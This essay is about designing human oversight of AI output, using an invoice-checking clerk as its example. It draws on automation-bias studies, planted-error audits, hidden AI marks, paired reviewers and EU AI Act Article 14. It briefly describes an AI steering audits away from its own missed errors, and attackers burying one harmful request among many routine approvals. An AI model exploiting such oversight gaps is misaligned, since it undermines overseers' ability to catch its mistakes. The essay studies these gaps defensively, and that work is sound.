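Measuring a clerk's catch rate with planted errors takes time. If a clerk catches 16 of 20 planted errors in a month, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If the clerk catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Monthly rankings of clerks would therefore mostly reflect luck.

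Planted errors also have to look real. Some weapons projected into X-ray images of bags line up badly with the other contents, which makes them easier to spot, so screeners' scores can overstate how well they detect real weapons. An office could avoid this by reusing mistakes its AI has actually made, as long as it removes them before any payments go out.

### Warnings and questions

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Some participants learned in training that they could check the aid's instructions against their gauges, while others learned that they had to. Others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of each group, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

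Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had a significant effect. Learning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six with the ordinary training to 2.59, but it didn't reduce omission errors. One likely reason is that people who have been warned can be suspicious of a wrong instruction, but have nothing to be suspicious of when an instruction is missing.

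Answering a question about the material takes a reviewer more work than responding to the word "Verify". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests asking reviewers at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on, or what evidence would change their minds. Nobody seems to have tested such questions on people reviewing an AI's work, and reviewers could soon learn to answer them by rote. The experiments with drivers suggest that questions help people who have stopped looking but may distract those already looking in the right place.

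A safer choice is a question that the clerk can answer only by opening the original invoice, such as what total it shows. If each answer takes ten seconds, asking about all 2,000 entries would take five and a half hours a week, while asking about one in ten would take about half an hour. The office should pick those entries at random, since an AI that picked them would tend to skip the mistakes it had failed to detect.

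### Breaks and rotation

Rest reduces fatigue and boredom. The evidence for it dates from the start of the field, when it restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers. People who set their own pace, like the English mammogram readers, may need it less.

Whether breaks are worth their cost depends on how common errors are. Suppose a clerk checks 360 invoices in two hours and catches 80% of the errors in the first half-hour but 70% after that. Three ten-minute breaks keep the rate at 80% and cost $30 in wages. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, the breaks prevent about 1.35 wrong payments, worth $68, but if only 1% are wrong, the breaks save $14.

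Rotation would lose less working time than rest, because the clerk does other useful work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. It isn't clear that other work restores attention as well as rest does. Neither rest nor rotation to an unrelated task will help a clerk who checks too little because the AI is usually right, since the AI will be just as reliable when the clerk comes back.

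### Tracking attention

Software could also monitor for lapses by recording a reviewer's eye movements, keystrokes or time per item. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes how a Swiss research centre used eye tracking to study airport screeners working with software that highlights weapons. Eye tracking is useful in research because it can show how long a screener looked at a threat, which helps to separate a failure to look at the threat from a failure to recognise it.

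Eye tracking is much less promising as a daily alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, eye movements were a poor indicator of who had caught a defect. Even an accurate tracker's alerts would often be wrong when people are usually attentive. Suppose a reviewer's mind wanders 5% of the time, and a tracker detects 80% of these lapses but also raises an alert in 10% of attentive moments. Only about 30% of its alerts would be correct (0.04 ÷ 0.135), and the rest would interrupt someone who was concentrating.

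Reviewers would bear most of the burden of attention monitoring because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns, employers could reuse the data to evaluate their performance. Reviewers might also learn to keep their eyes on the screen without taking much in. Planting errors for them to catch is also surveillance, but it measures whether they do the job.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

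A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the AI's verdict can't base that judgement on it. This should help most with errors the AI has missed, because reviewers who see the AI's marks first may assume that anything unmarked is correct.

The study by Taib and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much reading before seeing the AI's marks could help, although it did not test that order of work. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 wrong entries and the clerk acts on all 90 marks. If the clerk sees the marks from the start and catches 39% of the other ten errors, as the mammogram readers did with the AI, about six errors get through. If the clerk reads first and catches 71%, as the mammogram readers did without the AI, about three get through.

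This gain depends on the clerk sticking to the first judgement. A clerk who queries an entry and then sees that the AI found nothing wrong may withdraw the query, which is often sensible if the AI is good. The office could rule that the AI's marks may add queries but not remove them, though this would leave more needless queries. The clerk must also read every entry properly before seeing the AI's marks, which takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Users may also resent this way of working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites early evidence that people like a system less when it reduces their overreliance.

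Permanently hiding the AI's marks would be worse, since they contain useful information. The radiologists studied by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues were better at telling cancers from healthy cases when they had an AI's marks and scores, and the students in Skitka's study did better overall with an imperfect aid.

A compromise is to hide the marks on a random share of items. In Cymek and Manzey's experiment, second checkers worked less carefully when they could see a very accurate partner's verdicts, but not when the verdicts were hidden. The clerk should therefore read the unmarked items about as carefully as someone working alone, provided the screen makes clear that the marks are hidden, not absent. Whether that care would carry over to the marked items is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from flight simulators.

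### Handing the task back now and then

In the 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated engine display for 90 minutes while steering and managing fuel. In the first 40 minutes, they caught few of the automation's failures. One group then monitored the engine without automation for ten minutes. When the automation came back, this group caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

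In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly got the engine task back, and this also worked. This approach gives up less of the automation's help, but an office copying it would need to plant errors to find out who was monitoring poorly.

The ten minutes may have helped by giving people practice at spotting faults, by interrupting a routine, or by reminding them that faults happen. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and it measured the benefit for only the remaining 40 minutes. Switching a task between a person and software didn't seem to hurt performance. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues tested 24 adults, most of whom handed one of three flying tasks to software for ten minutes at a time, and found no significant loss when people took the task back. But with six people for each kind of task, that experiment could easily have missed a small loss.

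Bert Ruitenberg, writing for the international federation of air traffic controllers, warned that automation can reduce awareness and alertness, and argued that controllers should keep some manual work. An experiment in the same collection of papers shows that the timing of this work matters. The steering task was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and then hard again. People who took over the engine task during the easy period caught more automation failures than those who never did, and the advantage lasted into the final 20 minutes. People who switched between manual and automated control at times that did not match their workload did no better than those with constant automation.

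For the invoice clerk, the closest equivalent is to check some entries with the AI's marks hidden, which practises the skill the clerk will need when the AI misses something. Typing entries from scratch would take longer. If checking an entry takes 20 seconds and typing one takes two minutes, spending ten minutes in every 90 on typing would reduce the clerk's output by about 9%. Typing would also preserve a different skill, which the office may want if the AI breaks down.

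### Limiting what people have to approve

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending a person more decisions to approve becomes more dangerous past a certain point, because every routine request uses up attention that a harmful one may need. A reviewer who can read five requests a day carefully will start approving them without careful reading when there are 500. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a possible failure of these systems.

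Turan simulated a reviewer that becomes less reliable as requests pile up, so organisations can't use the results to determine how many requests are too many. The closest evidence from people is Anthropic's test of approval requests, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, though not necessarily because they were tired.

Limiting the number of items a reviewer checks can help even if attention doesn't fade, because the reviewer's time is limited. Suppose a reviewer has one hour and 300 items, and, as in the earlier model of checking time, the chance of missing an error after *t* minutes of checking is exp(−*t*/0.5). Checking all 300 items allows 12 seconds for each and catches 33% of the errors. Checking only the 30 riskiest allows two minutes for each and catches 98% of the errors among them. If those 30 items contain 80% of all the errors, the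 reviewer catches 79% overall.

The limit helps in this example as long as the 30 items contain at least a third of the errors. If they contain fewer, the filter makes oversight worse, and nobody will notice if people never see the items it lets through. The office should spend part of the hour checking a random sample of those items. For some actions, such as deleting a customer's records, the office may want a person's approval however unlikely an error is.

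### Adding a second person

Each of Skitka's pairs had a pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons, and a co-pilot, who helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. If the co-pilots had watched as well as the pilots, and independently of them, pairs should have missed about 1.3 fewer events than individuals. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected a difference that large.

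The multiplication may have kept the co-pilots busy, but shared responsibility probably caused some of their lapses in vigilance. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Pairs of reviewers do better when neither can rely on the other. In Cymek's experiments, people didn't reduce their effort when they couldn't see their partner's marks, or when they expected feedback on their own performance. A second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's decision, and each should get their own score.

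Even then, the office should consider whether one person taking longer would catch more errors for the same money. In the model of checking time, two people who each spend 20 seconds on an entry miss the same number of errors as one person who spends 40. A second person is better only if the two tend to overlook different things, or if one person couldn't stay attentive for that long. Pairing an accountant with someone who knows the suppliers makes much more sense than pairing two people with the same training and blind spots.

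### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the postponement in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

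Skitka's training experiment is a fairly direct test of whether awareness of automation bias is enough. The training reduced commission errors by about a third but did not change omission errors. A provider might therefore meet an awareness requirement by explaining automation bias well, and reviewers would still overlook problems the system failed to flag.

The article sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this rule where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which are some of the main uses of the technology.

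Requiring two reviewers to agree protects against false matches but also rejects some true ones. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. Two careful, independent reviewers would both confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer confirms whatever the first confirmed, the second review adds no protection and the figure remains 20%.

The article doesn't define "separately", so it's unclear whether the requirement prevents this. According to a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Such a log could show that two people clicked "confirm" without showing whether the second could see the first one's answer, so they could meet that standard and still loaf.

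A stricter reading, in which neither reviewer can see the other's decision, would address Cymek and Manzey's finding that second checkers check less, but it might not be enough. In the experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, people at separate workstations checked less when they believed that only the pair's combined result would count. So each reviewer would also need an individual record of their decisions, ideally including decisions on planted false matches.

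Both reviewers would still start from the same AI suggestion, and the same lookalikes may fool them both. If half of all false matches are close lookalikes, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 38% of those and 2% of the rest, each still confirms 20% of false matches overall. But both will confirm about 7%, nearly twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. An agency could show each reviewer several faces without revealing which one the AI chose, and ask which of them matches, if any. The article doesn't require this, and its value here is inferred from how marks and verdicts affect people in other tasks.

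### A role for the invoice clerk

Here is how an office might combine these measures for a clerk who checks 2,000 invoice entries a week, about 100 of them wrong. The AI enters the data and marks uncertain entries. "Direct" means experimenters tested the measure itself on people monitoring or checking something other than invoices.

| Choice | Direct evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk gets a personal score that counts wrong payments at $50 and needless queries at $5 | Accountable students made fewer errors, but pilots showed no significant change | That weighting the two by cost sets the right threshold |
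| The office plants ten of the AI's past mistakes each week and tells the clerk about any misses | Feedback on misses helped students on a watch | That ten a week is enough, and that it helps with documents |
| Training covers the AI's wrong marks and the errors it fails to mark | Similar training reduced commission errors but not omission errors | That real examples from the office would do better |
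| The AI's marks are hidden on 200 entries chosen at random | Ten minutes without automation improved later monitoring, and checkers who couldn't see a partner's verdicts didn't ease off | That the care carries over to the other 1,800 |
| The clerk sets the pace and alternates checking with other work | Rest restored performance on a long watch | That other work does the same |
| A colleague also checks the 50 largest payments, without seeing the clerk's decisions, and gets a personal score | Blind checking and individual feedback each prevented loafing | That large payments are the best use of a second person |
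| Nobody tracks the clerk's eyes or keystrokes | Eye movements were a poor guide to whether programmers caught defects | That the burden on the clerk outweighs any benefit |

Checking 2,000 entries at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours. If the clerk spends 48 seconds on each of the 200 entries with hidden marks, and the colleague spends as long on each of the 50 largest payments, this adds a little over two hours of work, or about $135 at a dollar a minute. Excluding setup time, the measures cover their cost if they prevent three wrong payments a week.

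An office with ten clerks could plant errors for all of them and apply the other measures to five chosen at random. If the measures raised the catch rate from 65% to 80%, the office would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with about 140 planted errors in each group. That would take three weeks, or longer if the clerks differed a lot. A rise of three percentage points would cover the cost of the measures, but detecting it would take about 3,900 planted errors in each group, or a year and a half of checking.
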